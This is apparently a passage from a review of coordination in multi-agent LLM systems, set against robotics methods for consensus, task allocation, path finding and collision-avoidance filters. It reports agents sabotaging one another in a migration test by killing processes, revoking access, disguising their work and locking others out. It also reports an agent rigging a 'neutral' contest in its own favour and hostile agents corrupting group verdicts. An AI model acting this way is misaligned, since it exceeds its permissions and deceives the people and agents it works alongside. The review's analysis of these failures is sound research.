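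Lee and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that relies on each sender's stated confidence. Their groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile agent that always claimed full confidence. In fully connected groups using the earlier method, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50% on 100 maths problems and from 85% to 17% on 30 commonsense questions. With the new filter, it fell only slightly, from 81% to 78% on the maths problems and from 83% to 82% on the commonsense questions. The filter depends on each agent's ability to recognise a wrong answer, and Lee and colleagues tested it only on questions with a definite correct answer.

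Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, use separate evaluator agents to score answers. Each evaluator rates every answer on several criteria, and software combines the ratings by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In one worked example with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators but a hostile answer with seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. The geometric median limits how far a hostile minority can move a score, but a small shift can still change the ranking when honest evaluators disagree. The hostile answers in this test were easy to spot because they contained advertisements and altered numbers.

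All of these methods need a credible limit on the number of bad members, which is hard to justify when the agents are copies of one model. Suppose ten agents, enough to tolerate three faults, each have a 5% chance of getting a question wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of four or more errors is about 1 in 1,000, but if the copies always fail together, it is 1 in 20. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) therefore proposes choosing reviewers from different model families and measuring how often they fail together, though different families may still share training data.

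Agents that write in ordinary language also need a test for whether they agree. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for groups of ten agents, two of them hostile. The agents judged whether evidence supported a climate claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and gave their reasons.

Hostile agents can change the outcome of a vote. In one case, the honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient". Two hostile agents voted "support", which tied the vote at five each, and the protocol's tie-break rule favoured "support", so the group certified the honest minority's verdict. Requiring the winner to lead by more votes than there are hostile agents (here, at least three votes) prevents this, but it reduced the share of claims on which the group reached a decision from 90% to 72%.

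Xu and colleagues found no comparable rule for the reasons. They used a language encoder to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings would lie close together. The hostile agents gave the same verdict as most honest agents but corrupted the reasoning, for instance by widening the period a claim covered. The corrupted texts typically lay 0.58 to 0.85 radians from the centre of the honest texts. Keeping 90% of the honest texts required a cut-off of 0.99 radians, which would also accept the typical corrupted text. In a pilot with ten claims, every agreement the protocol certified included corrupted reasoning.

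Counting shared words caught between 38% and 80% of the attacks, depending on their type, while the encoder caught at most 8%. Both methods were set to reject 5% of honest texts. An attacker could defeat word counting by copying the honest agents' vocabulary and changing how the words relate to one another.

The format of the answers mattered more than the encoder. When Xu and colleagues replaced free text with answers of at most six words, the typical distance between an honest answer and the honest centre fell from 0.43 to 0.02 radians. Attack answers stayed about 0.7 radians away, so a cut-off could separate most of them from the honest ones. But the honest answers were then nearly identical, so a program could have checked whether the words matched instead.

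## Dividing the work among agents

A group that agrees on a goal still has to decide which member does what. Roboticists call this task allocation. They usually start with a given list of tasks, such as packages to fetch from shelves, and match robots to them. A team of LLM agents, however, often receives a single request, such as a new software feature, and has to divide it into tasks before any agent can take one.

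### What makes an assignment hard to find

*A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) classifies allocation problems by whether a robot can do several tasks at once, whether a task can need several robots, and whether the fleet plans future assignments or only assigns current tasks. In the simplest case, each robot does one task at a time, each task needs one robot, and the fleet doesn't plan ahead. A computer can find the best assignment quickly in this case. On a processor from around 2000, Gerkey and Matarić solved random problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in less than a second. Planning a schedule for each robot is NP-hard, and so is forming teams for tasks like the large warehouse packages, which need three robots each. For these problems, designers usually settle for a good assignment instead of the best one.

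To compare assignments, each robot estimates its utility for each task, defined as the expected quality of its work minus the expected cost. The utility is zero if the robot can't do the task or if the cost exceeds the quality. A robot that would map a building with quality 20 and cost 10 therefore has the same utility as one with quality 15 and cost 5. Sensor noise makes these estimates inexact, but the theory assumes that every robot can make them and that all robots use the same scale.

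The classification also assumes that tasks are independent, so no task has to wait for another. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* extends it to tasks whose values and constraints depend on one another. Most software work involves such tasks. For example, an agent can't finish the tests for a feature until another agent has decided how the feature should behave.

### Greedy awards and prices

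Suppose two robots can do one task each, and they value the tasks as follows:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 | 9 |
| Robot B | 9 | 0 |

A greedy method picks the robot-task pair with the highest value, removes both from consideration, and repeats. It gives task 1 to robot A for a value of 10, which leaves robot B with a task it can't do, so the total is 10. The best assignment gives task 2 to A and task 1 to B, for a total of 18. The greedy method misses this assignment because it ignores how giving task 1 to A limits B's options.

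The greedy total is always at least half of the best total. Each award rules out at most two pairings from the best assignment, one with the same robot and one with the same task, and neither can be worth more than the pairing the method chose. The total can be exactly half. If A valued both tasks at 10 and B valued only task 1, also at 10, a tie-break that gave task 1 to A would yield 10 instead of 20.

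When tasks arrive one at a time and robots can't switch tasks, the guarantee is weaker. Giving each new task to the best-suited free robot achieves at least a third of what a planner who knew all the tasks in advance could. Gerkey and Matarić cite a proof that no other rule can guarantee more.

An auction with rising prices finds the best assignment. In the example, both prices start at zero and both robots bid for task 1. Once the price of task 1 rises past 1, A's profit on it drops below the 9 A would make on task 2, so A switches. B keeps task 1, and the total is 18. A learns from the price how much another robot values the task, information the greedy method lacks. A central computer can get the same result by applying the Hungarian method, an algorithm from 1955, to the full table of values. For fleets of fewer than about 200 robots, Gerkey and Matarić recommend the central computation,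 which needs more messages than an auction but runs faster.

### Bidding without a central planner

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers can allocate work by bidding. A computer with a task acts as its manager and announces it to the others. Those able to do the task reply with bids, and the manager awards it to the best bidder. The winner can divide its task and announce the parts in the same way, so no computer is permanently in charge. The protocol determines which computers communicate with each other, but it doesn't ensure a good total. If the manager in the example announces task 1 first, A wins it and the total is 10 again.

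The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) does without managers. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, designed it for fleets in which each vehicle can take several tasks and talks only to its neighbours. Each robot repeats two steps:

1. It builds a bundle, an ordered list of tasks. It keeps adding the task that would bring it the most extra value, as long as its bid beats the highest bid it knows of.
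2. It exchanges the highest known bids, and the names of the bidders, with its neighbours. If another robot has outbid it, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it priced those on the assumption that it would do the dropped one.

The second step is a form of consensus in which the robots converge on the highest bid instead of the average. In the final assignment, no two robots claim the same task, even if they have inconsistent information about the world.

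In the two-robot example, both robots bid on task 1, A wins with 10, and B is left with nothing useful to do. CBBA shares the greedy method's weakness and its guarantee of at least half the best value. The guarantee holds only if a task never becomes more valuable to a robot because of tasks already in its bundle, a condition called diminishing marginal gain. Two packages on the same distant shelf break this condition if value depends on distance travelled, since a robot already going there for one can collect the other with hardly any extra travel.

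CBBA's exchanges can also overload a radio network. In *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aznar, Pujol and Díez, 2026), simulated robots negotiated mainly after significant events, such as a finished task or a failed action. They completed about as many tasks as robots using communication-heavy methods, often with a tenth of the network traffic.

All of these methods depend on honest and accurate bids. Because the highest bid wins, a robot that overrates itself will get tasks that others would do better, and its neighbours cannot detect this from the bids alone.

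### Orchestrators and subagents

An orchestrator resembles Smith's manager, except that it assigns tasks without taking bids. It writes instructions for each subagent, and may check the work and send new instructions over several rounds. In the simplest version, subagents communicate only with the orchestrator.

Bidding would often be pointless in such a team. Robots bid differently because they differ in position, battery charge and equipment. Subagents that run on the same model differ only in their instructions and context, so their bids would differ mostly by chance. The orchestrator also rarely has to choose among a few free workers, because software can start another copy of the model. The harder decisions are how to divide the task and what to tell each subagent, which has only the information that its instructions and tools provide.

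Bids would be more useful in a team that mixes models or tools, but an LLM agent's opinion of its own ability is a poor basis for a bid. In Lee and colleagues' tests, described in the previous section, a method that relied on stated confidence failed badly when one hostile agent always claimed to be certain. An honest but overconfident agent could win work the same way.

Recent robotics research offers two substitutes. In *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), each robot lists its capabilities in a shared registry, with the conditions under which it can use them. A robot that needs a secured door opened looks up which others can open it and sends a request, which the receiving robot can accept, defer, negotiate or refuse. A registry shows whether a robot can do a task but not how well. Guillet, Grand and Lesire (2025) presented a version of CBBA in which agents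 can bid on one another's behalf, and a human can take over all the bidding. An orchestrator could likewise bid for each agent, using records of the agent's past work to estimate its ability.

The most common substitute in LLM teams is to check the work afterwards. This would be wasteful in a warehouse, because the wrong robot would already have crossed the building. In coding, an orchestrator can run the tests, discard a bad result and reassign the part, though the computation used for the failed attempt is wasted.

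In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, used this approach to run hundreds of agents at the same time for close to a week. They wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. According to ZenML, a software company that summarised the project, Cursor had first tried a flat group of peers, but the agents delayed one another by locking shared work and avoided risky tasks. Cursor then moved to a hierarchy. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes how planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The sub-planners resemble Smith's contractors, which could divide their own tasks further.

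Cursor reports that the workers added code to the same branch (the shared version of the project) with "minimal conflicts". This is Cursor's own assessment, and the number of lines is a poor measure of how well the browser works. In another run, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another. The result passed early automated checks, but Cursor wrote that it still needed careful review.

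### Why early teams failed

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the best-known catalogue of failures in LLM teams. They collected 1,642 records of teams working in seven software frameworks. Human annotators identified 14 types of failure, and an LLM then labelled all the records. The teams failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. These rates are out of date because the models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, but later researchers still use the categories.

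Flaws in how developers set up the team accounted for 44.2% of the failures. Agents ignored the task's requirements, repeated completed steps or didn't recognise when to stop. Another 32.3% were breakdowns between or within agents during the work. For example, an agent failed to ask for missing information or acted against its own reasoning. In the remaining 23.5%, the team didn't check its work properly, and either stopped too early or approved a faulty result.

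Only part of this list concerns coordination in the robotics sense, because a single agent can also repeat a step or stop too early. The causes also overlap, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* allows several labels for each failed run.

Cemri and colleagues tested two fixes on a team of agents that play different roles in a software company. Describing each role more clearly raised the team's success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and adding a check that the program met the user's overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. Neither fix made the team reliable, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that the failures need more complex solutions.

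### When a team does better than one agent

A team uses more computation than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to hold the budget constant. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this for 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents whose outputs software simply joined together;
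- subagents under an orchestrator;
- peers that debated with one another;
- a hybrid with an orchestrator and some messages between peers.

Across all the benchmarks, teams did about as well as single agents, with an average change of −0.3%, but results differed greatly between tasks. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with an orchestrator 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The work was easy to divide. One subagent read regulatory news, another went through company filings and another assessed the effects on operations. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and didn't search widely enough.

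On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Success fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 28.2% with an orchestrator and 17.0% with independent agents. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents used up the budget they needed for reasoning.

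The two benchmarks scored almost the same on the researchers' measure of complexity, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast. The difference is whether the parts can be done independently, the condition Gerkey and Matarić set for tasks in robotics. Effects on the other benchmarks were smaller. Debating peers did 9.2% better on web research, while all the teams did between 2% and 15% worse on repairing software.

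As a rule of thumb, Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 94% of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. But on a set of office tasks, debate among peer agents improved performance by 5.6% even though a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The evidence for the rule is also weak, because there were only six benchmarks and results from the same benchmark resemble one another. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the link between single-agent success and the value of extra agents was no longer statistically significant.

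They also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, against 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These factors estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

Agents in larger teams spend more of their effort coordinating with one another. In a curve fitted to the results, the number of reasoning turns nearly triples when a team grows from three agents to six. Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, agents in teams larger than three or four have too little left for their own work. However, in a separate test with up to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weaker model, improved up to a size of seven agents.

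The strongest models in these tests were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. If the 45% rule holds, fewer tasks will be worth giving to a team as models improve. Because the budget was fixed, the tests also leave out a common reason for using a team, which is to run more computation at once and finish sooner.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how token use changes as more agents work together to build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, so that size was best for spreading the load, but total token use kept growing with team size.

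### Agents that divide the work themselves

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether agents could organise a large job without an orchestrator to assign the parts. It asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had the same prompt and its own virtual machine. The agents shared a forum to discuss the work and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to different sections of the projects' core code.

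With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the coordinating agents and 310,000 for the independent ones. But roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside the core code, where the independent agents hadn't been told to look. Within the core code, both groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The coordinating agents' advantage in the raw totals may therefore come from being free to search in easier places, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of coordination.

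The methods found largely different flaws. The coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 that the independent agents found, so running both methods was more thorough than running either alone. The coordinating agents also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw, although nobody had assigned these to them. Anthropic expects such specialisation to outperform uncoordinated search in future. The choice of model made a larger difference in this test. A coordinating team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

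An agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil another agent's search, but Anthropic's other test used a task whose parts depend on one another. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent had its own machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted their changes as pull requests, proposals to merge new code into the main version.

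Teams of the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a smaller share of their work as the teams grew. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 team opened 980, but they completed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents in the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of their work, but mainly by staying out of their teammates' files. Only Sonnet 5 teams merged a large share of their work while also doing substantial work on shared files.

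Formal organisation made little difference. Anthropic tried a prompt that told agents to form teams, one that specified the teams, and one that made a single agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. All three produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace that human players couldn't follow. A high merge rate therefore shows that the agents' changes were compatible, but the product can still be bad.

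## Sharing space and resources without blocking one another

Once a robot has a task, it still has to reach its destination through aisles full of other robots. Fleet software usually solves this by planning which robot may occupy each piece of floor at each moment. LLM agents share files, job queues and machines instead of floor space, and they often start using them without reserving them first.

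### Paths that never clash

Multi-agent path finding is the problem of moving every robot in a group from its start to its own goal without collisions. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard version. The floor is a grid of cells, and in each time step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots may not be in the same cell at once, and neighbours may not swap cells, because they would have to drive through each other. Most search-based planners let a robot enter a cell in the same step that another leaves it.

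A planner can minimise the number of steps until the last robot arrives, called the makespan, or the total number of steps all the robots take, called the sum of costs. In a warehouse, each robot gets a new goal when it reaches its current one, so planning never ends, and the usual score is the number of tasks completed.

Yu (2015), in *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs*, notes that known methods can find a plan that works in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows only as a power of the problem's size. Finding the best plan is much harder. A robot on a grid has up to five options in each step, so ten robots have up to about 9.8 million joint options for a single step.

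Yu proved that planning the best paths for a team of robots is NP-hard, even on flat maps without bridges or tunnels. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a map by making each true-or-false variable a corridor and each condition a robot. Robots whose conditions require the variable to be true travel down the corridor, and those whose conditions require it to be false travel up. Every robot can arrive on time only if no corridor carries traffic in both directions, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for planning the best paths would therefore also solve these puzzles, which are themselves NP-hard.

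In this proof, two-way traffic makes the problem hard, so Yu recommends changing the building as well as the algorithm. One-way "highways" through a warehouse lengthen some trips but prevent most head-on meetings.

The planner must also choose what to optimise. In one of Yu's examples, four robots each have a shortest route of three cells, all through the same passage. They have to go through one at a time, so the fourth would arrive after six steps. If it took a five-cell detour instead, it would arrive after five. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (2015) considers total time, makespan (the time until the last robot arrives), total distance and longest distance. It shows that for any two of these, some problems have no plan that minimises both.

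### Two robots and one side pocket

*Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding* (Sharon, Stern and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that plans for each robot separately and deals with clashes only when they appear. The method finds the plan with the lowest sum of costs without searching through all the joint moves.

Suppose a corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with a side pocket next to cell 3. Robot A starts in cell 1 and needs to reach a charger in the pocket. Robot B starts in cell 5 and needs to reach cell 1. The search goes as follows:

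1. It plans for each robot as if the other didn't exist. A goes through cells 2 and 3 into the pocket in three steps. B drives straight down the corridor in four. The total is 7.
2. It looks for the first conflict. Both robots would be in cell 3 after two steps.
3. It branches on who yields. One branch forbids A from being in cell 3 at that moment, and the other forbids B.
4. It replans only for the robot that has to yield. In either branch, that robot waits for one step, and the total rises to 8.
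5. It checks the new plans. If A yields, it is in cell 2 when B is in cell 3, and the two then try to swap cells. If B yields, A turns into the pocket just as B enters cell 3, and there is no conflict. The search returns this plan.

If both new plans had contained conflicts, the search would have branched again, always starting from the plan with the lowest total. This order makes the result optimal. At most one robot can be in cell 3 after two steps, so every workable plan is still allowed in at least one branch. Each branch's total is also the lowest its restrictions allow, because the search ignores conflicts it hasn't yet found. When the remaining plan with the lowest total has no conflicts, no other workable plan can have a lower total.

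Now suppose A needs to reach cell 5 instead. One robot has to enter the pocket, let the other pass and come out again. The lowest possible total is 11, compared with 8 if each robot had the corridor to itself. Before the search accepts a total of 11, it has to rule out every plan it has generated with a lower total. In those plans, a robot waits for a step or two, which only moves the clash to another part of the corridor.

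This can take a very long time. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (2021) measured the effect in plain corridors, where one robot has to wait outside until the other has come through. The number of plans the search examined grew as 2ᵏ⁺¹, where k is the length of the corridor. That is 16 for a length of three and would be about two million for a length of twenty. Branching on the whole corridor settles the conflict in a single branching step and still gives the best plan. One branch forbids the first robot from reaching the far end until the second has had time to come through, and the other branch does the reverse.

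Conflict-based search can also run forever when a problem has no solution. If the corridor had no pocket and the robots had to trade ends, the search would keep adding restrictions without stopping. Sharon and colleagues therefore need a separate test for whether a solution exists.

### Faster planners and deadlock

*The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Combrink, Roselli and Fabian, 2026) reports that planners that guarantee the best solution can handle the low hundreds of robots, while approximate planners can handle thousands.

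One fast method plans for the robots one at a time. Each finished path goes into a reservation table, which lists the cells taken at each step, and later robots must plan around those reservations. The result depends on the order in which the robots plan. In the first example above, if A plans first, B waits for one step and the plan is as good as the one from conflict-based search. If B plans first, it reserves cell 3 before A can get to the pocket. A then has nowhere to go as B comes down the corridor, so the planner finds no path for A. Sharon and colleagues note that such planners can deadlock when there are too many robots and that their solutions may be far from the best.

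Another fast method, priority inheritance with backtracking, plans just one step ahead. If a robot with high priority wants an occupied cell, the robot in that cell inherits the priority and has to move out, pushing a third robot along if necessary. If the chain reaches a dead end, the first robot tries a different cell.

A deadlock is a state in which every member of a group waits for another member, so none can proceed. Suppose four robots stand in a two-by-two block of cells, each needs to move to the next cell clockwise, and each will move only into an empty cell. None will ever move. A central planner could break the deadlock by telling all four to move at the same moment, but a robot that decides alone has no guarantee that the others will move. Limits on speed and distance, the subject of the next section, will keep the robots from colliding but won't get them moving, so the fleet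 is safe but not live, in the terms used at the start.

Some deadlocks disappear if the robots can trade goals. If A and B were interchangeable, each could take the goal on its own side and they would never have to pass each other. Planning also becomes easier, because an algorithm can find a solution in polynomial time when any robot may take any goal. In *Concurrent-Allocation Task Execution for Multi-Robot Path-Crossing-Minimal Navigation in Obstacle Environments*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2025) have robots reassign target points among themselves while they move, and present this as a possible way out of deadlocks at narrow gaps.

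### How well current fleets cope

The League of Robot Runners is a competition, sponsored by Amazon Robotics, in which programs direct large simulated fleets. Its 2024/5 season drew 1,513 submissions from 50 teams, according to Chen Zhe (2026), in *[2nd CFP] League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*

In October 2026, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, compared a new planner with the top two entries from 2024. They used a competition map with 819 open cells and between 100 and 800 robots. Dividing the number of completed tasks by the length of each run gives the following rates:

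| Robots | Tasks per step, better 2024 entry | Tasks per step, new planner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| 200 | 2.03 | 2.26 |
| 400 | 2.98 | 3.31 |
| 700 | 2.61 | 2.79 |
| 800 | 1.58 | 2.13 |

Both columns peak at 400 robots. Beyond that, extra robots get in the way more than they help, and 800 robots leave only 19 cells free. The new planner has its largest advantage, 35%, on this most crowded version.

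Eder and colleagues had a coding agent develop the planner by repeatedly revising the program and testing each version in simulation, which took about 42 hours and cost about $700. On the map with 800 robots, early versions based on priority inheritance got stuck after 54 tasks. The total rose to about 2,400, partly because waiting robots now turned in advance towards their next move, and the final version completed about 4,250. The finished planner is an ordinary program, so the fleet doesn't depend on a language model while it runs.

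They used the same approach on simulations of warehouses built by KNAPP, a logistics company. In the main test, 65 robots completed 775 orders an hour, compared with 488 under KNAPP's own planner, which the company had tuned for that site. (The new planner also did better on five other layouts, but KNAPP hadn't tuned its planner for those, so they are a weaker comparison.)

The warehouse planner also guarantees liveness. Under the proof's assumptions, every order it accepts will be completed unless someone withdraws or replaces it. The planner keeps a set of parking positions, more of them than there are robots, and allows a move only if all the robots could still get back to these positions. From there, it can bring any robot to any position by shifting the others through the gaps, as in a sliding puzzle. If the oldest order has waited too long, the planner stops normal traffic, sends the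 robots back and serves that order first. An early version enforced the guarantee so strictly that robots moved almost one at a time, and it completed hardly any orders. Later versions kept the guarantee but let robots move together whenever a way back remained.

All grid-based plans rest on simplifications. If cells are one metre apart, round robots wider than about 71 centimetres could touch when A turns into the pocket while B moves into the cell behind it. The grid also wastes time because it rules out diagonal moves and makes every robot move in step. Combrink and colleagues estimate that planning in continuous time with a wider range of moves reduces the robots' total travel time by at least 5% on average on narrow maps and 17% on open ones. Doubling the grid's resolution recovers less than 3%.

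A conflict-free plan can still fail if one robot runs late and stays in a cell a step too long. Stern and colleagues describe plans with enough slack for any robot to fall a set number of steps behind without causing a conflict. The 2026 edition of the League of Robot Runners added random delays to represent mechanical faults and communication problems.

### A job queue without reservations

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic had LLM agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

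The result resembles the overcrowded grid, where more robots meant fewer finished tasks. Each agent had a reason to ask so often, because an agent that asks rarely loses its place to those that ask constantly. The experiment shows that this kind of congestion can occur. But Anthropic gives figures for only one run and doesn't state the system's capacity, so we can't tell how common the congestion is or how many jobs an orderly queue would have let through.

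Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on good practice, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how cooperative the model is. A reservation system wouldn't depend on any of these. If the queue gave each job a numbered ticket and ignored repeated requests, an agent would gain nothing by asking 30 times a second.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

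In Anthropic's other experiment, agents received orders that couldn't all be carried out. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same server software from Python into a different programming language. Each agent had its own machine, and all three could reach the software on a fourth. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran it 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

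All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They shut down one another's programs, cut off one another's access and disguised their own work as someone else's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. A run counted as a truce only if all three agents agreed on a resolution.

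The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. With Claude Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

Agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. In many of these runs, they left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

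The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of its runs, and in some with Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and negotiating. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action more quickly. Each run also used three copies of one model, so the truce rate may not hold for agents from different companies.

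### Which remedies carry over

Locks are the closest software equivalent of a reserved cell. An agent locks a file before changing it, and the others wait. Locks can also cause deadlock. One agent may hold the database file and wait for the interface file while another holds the interface file and waits for the database file. Programmers have long had remedies for this. If every agent takes its locks in the same fixed order, a ring of waiting agents can't form. If locks expire after a set time, an agent that stops working or forgets to release a file can't block the others for good. Neither rule prevents ordinary delays like those in Cursor's early team of peer agents.

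A lock also has to be one that the agents can't remove. A robot can't drive through another robot, whatever the reservation table contains, but nothing physical enforces a software lock. The agents in the migration test had enough control over the shared machine to cut off one another's access, and an agent with such rights could also remove a lock. The operator would have to limit those rights or put the lock in a system that the agents can't change.

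Coding teams often avoid locks by letting each agent work on its own copy of the code and checking for conflicts when it submits its changes. This resembles conflict-based search, in which robots first plan alone and then replan if their paths clash. But the search compares both ways of resolving a conflict before any robot moves, and replanning a path takes a fraction of a second, whereas a coding agent discovers a conflict after it has done the work. The check at submission can also miss conflicts. A robot's path lists every cell and time, so the planner can find every clash on the grid, but two code changes can be incompatible even if they affect different files. For instance, one agent's code might start storing prices in cents while another's still reads them as dollars.

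Priority rules from robot teams also work well for LLM agents when every agent can eventually get what it needs. Serving the oldest request first, as the warehouse planner does with overdue orders, would have given every job in the queue a turn. It would not have helped in the migration test, because the software can end up in only one language. Whichever agent went first, the next would have replaced its work.

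In robotics, the equivalent problem is two robots that must park in the same cell. Planners rule this out by definition because each robot has its own goal, and Sharon and colleagues also assume that the robots fully cooperate. If someone assigns two robots the same final cell, no order of travel will produce a valid plan, and a person has to change one of the goals. The agents that stopped and asked for human help were likewise leaving the conflict for a person to resolve.

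In several runs, Mythos 5 agents decided without a human by holding a contest to see which language made the software perform best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two conceded and abandoned their orders. This ended the conflict, but a user who needed the software in one of the losing languages would not have had it.

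## Safety limits enforced while the system runs

A route planner decides in advance where each robot will be, but robots run late and people step into the aisle. Fleets also need a safety filter, a layer that checks each proposed command and changes it only as much as needed to keep the system in a safe state.

### Sharing the work of avoiding a collision

Suppose two robots meet head-on and each assumes that the other will hold its course. Both swerve by the full amount needed. At the next check both find that they have more room than they need, so they turn back, and they may wobble from side to side as they approach. Reciprocal collision avoidance prevents this by giving each robot half the responsibility. Van den Berg, Guy and colleagues set out the best-known version in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011). Each robot repeats three steps:

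1. It measures its neighbour's position and velocity, and works out which relative velocities would bring the two too close within a set time, such as two seconds.
2. If their current relative velocity is one of these, it finds the smallest change that would make it safe.
3. It makes half of that change and relies on the neighbour to make the other half.

When a robot has several neighbours, each one rules out some of the robot's possible velocities, and the robot picks the remaining velocity closest to the one it would otherwise choose.

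For example, two robots that start 3 m apart drive towards each other at 1 m/s each and must stay at least 1 m apart. The smallest sufficient change to their relative velocity is 0.67 m/s, mostly sideways. Each robot reduces its forward speed by 0.11 m/s and moves to its own left at 0.31 m/s, and they pass exactly 1 m apart.

If only one robot does its half, the two will be on course to pass 0.49 m apart. The cooperative robot recalculates several times a second and may still get clear, but the guarantee no longer holds. If one robot veers to its left and the other to its right, they move to the same side of the aisle and the sideways corrections cancel out. A robot can make the whole correction itself when it knows an obstacle won't react, as with a pallet, but it risks a collision if it wrongly expects the other robot to cooperate.

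*Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) points out another weakness of velocity-based methods. These methods need little computation, but they assume that robots can change speed instantly, which makes them unsuitable for fast manoeuvres.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, expresses safety as a number that is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter accepts a command only if

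dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. When h is large it may fall quickly, but as it approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly. If h starts at 8 and γ is 1, it will always be at least 8e⁻ᵗ after t seconds, so it never reaches zero. The filter checks only the present moment, yet the robots stay safe for as long as they meet the condition.

For the two robots above, let h be the squared distance between them minus 1. At 3 m, h is 8. If the robots close at speed c, h changes at a rate of −2 × 3 × c, which is −12 per second at their current closing speed of 2 m/s. With γ = 1 the lowest permitted rate is −8, so c must fall to 8/6, or about 1.33 m/s. If they share the correction equally, each slows from 1 m/s to 0.67 m/s. The limit tightens as they approach:

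| Distance | h | Highest permitted closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 15 | 1.88 m/s |
| 3 m | 8 | 1.33 m/s |
| 2 m | 3 | 0.75 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.25 | 0.42 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.21 | 0.10 m/s |

A filter that had been running all along would have started slowing the robots at 4.24 m. With γ = 2, it would have started at 2.41 m, but the robots would then have had to brake more than twice as hard.

Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the robot's controller proposed. This requires no knowledge of how the controller works. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where remote users run their own programs on real robots while a barrier filter corrects unsafe commands more than 30 times a second. The same kind of filter can correct unsafe commands when a language model directs the robots.

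### From two robots to a team

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt extended the method to teams of robots with limited acceleration. Their h compares a pair's closing speed with the highest speed from which the two could still stop in time:

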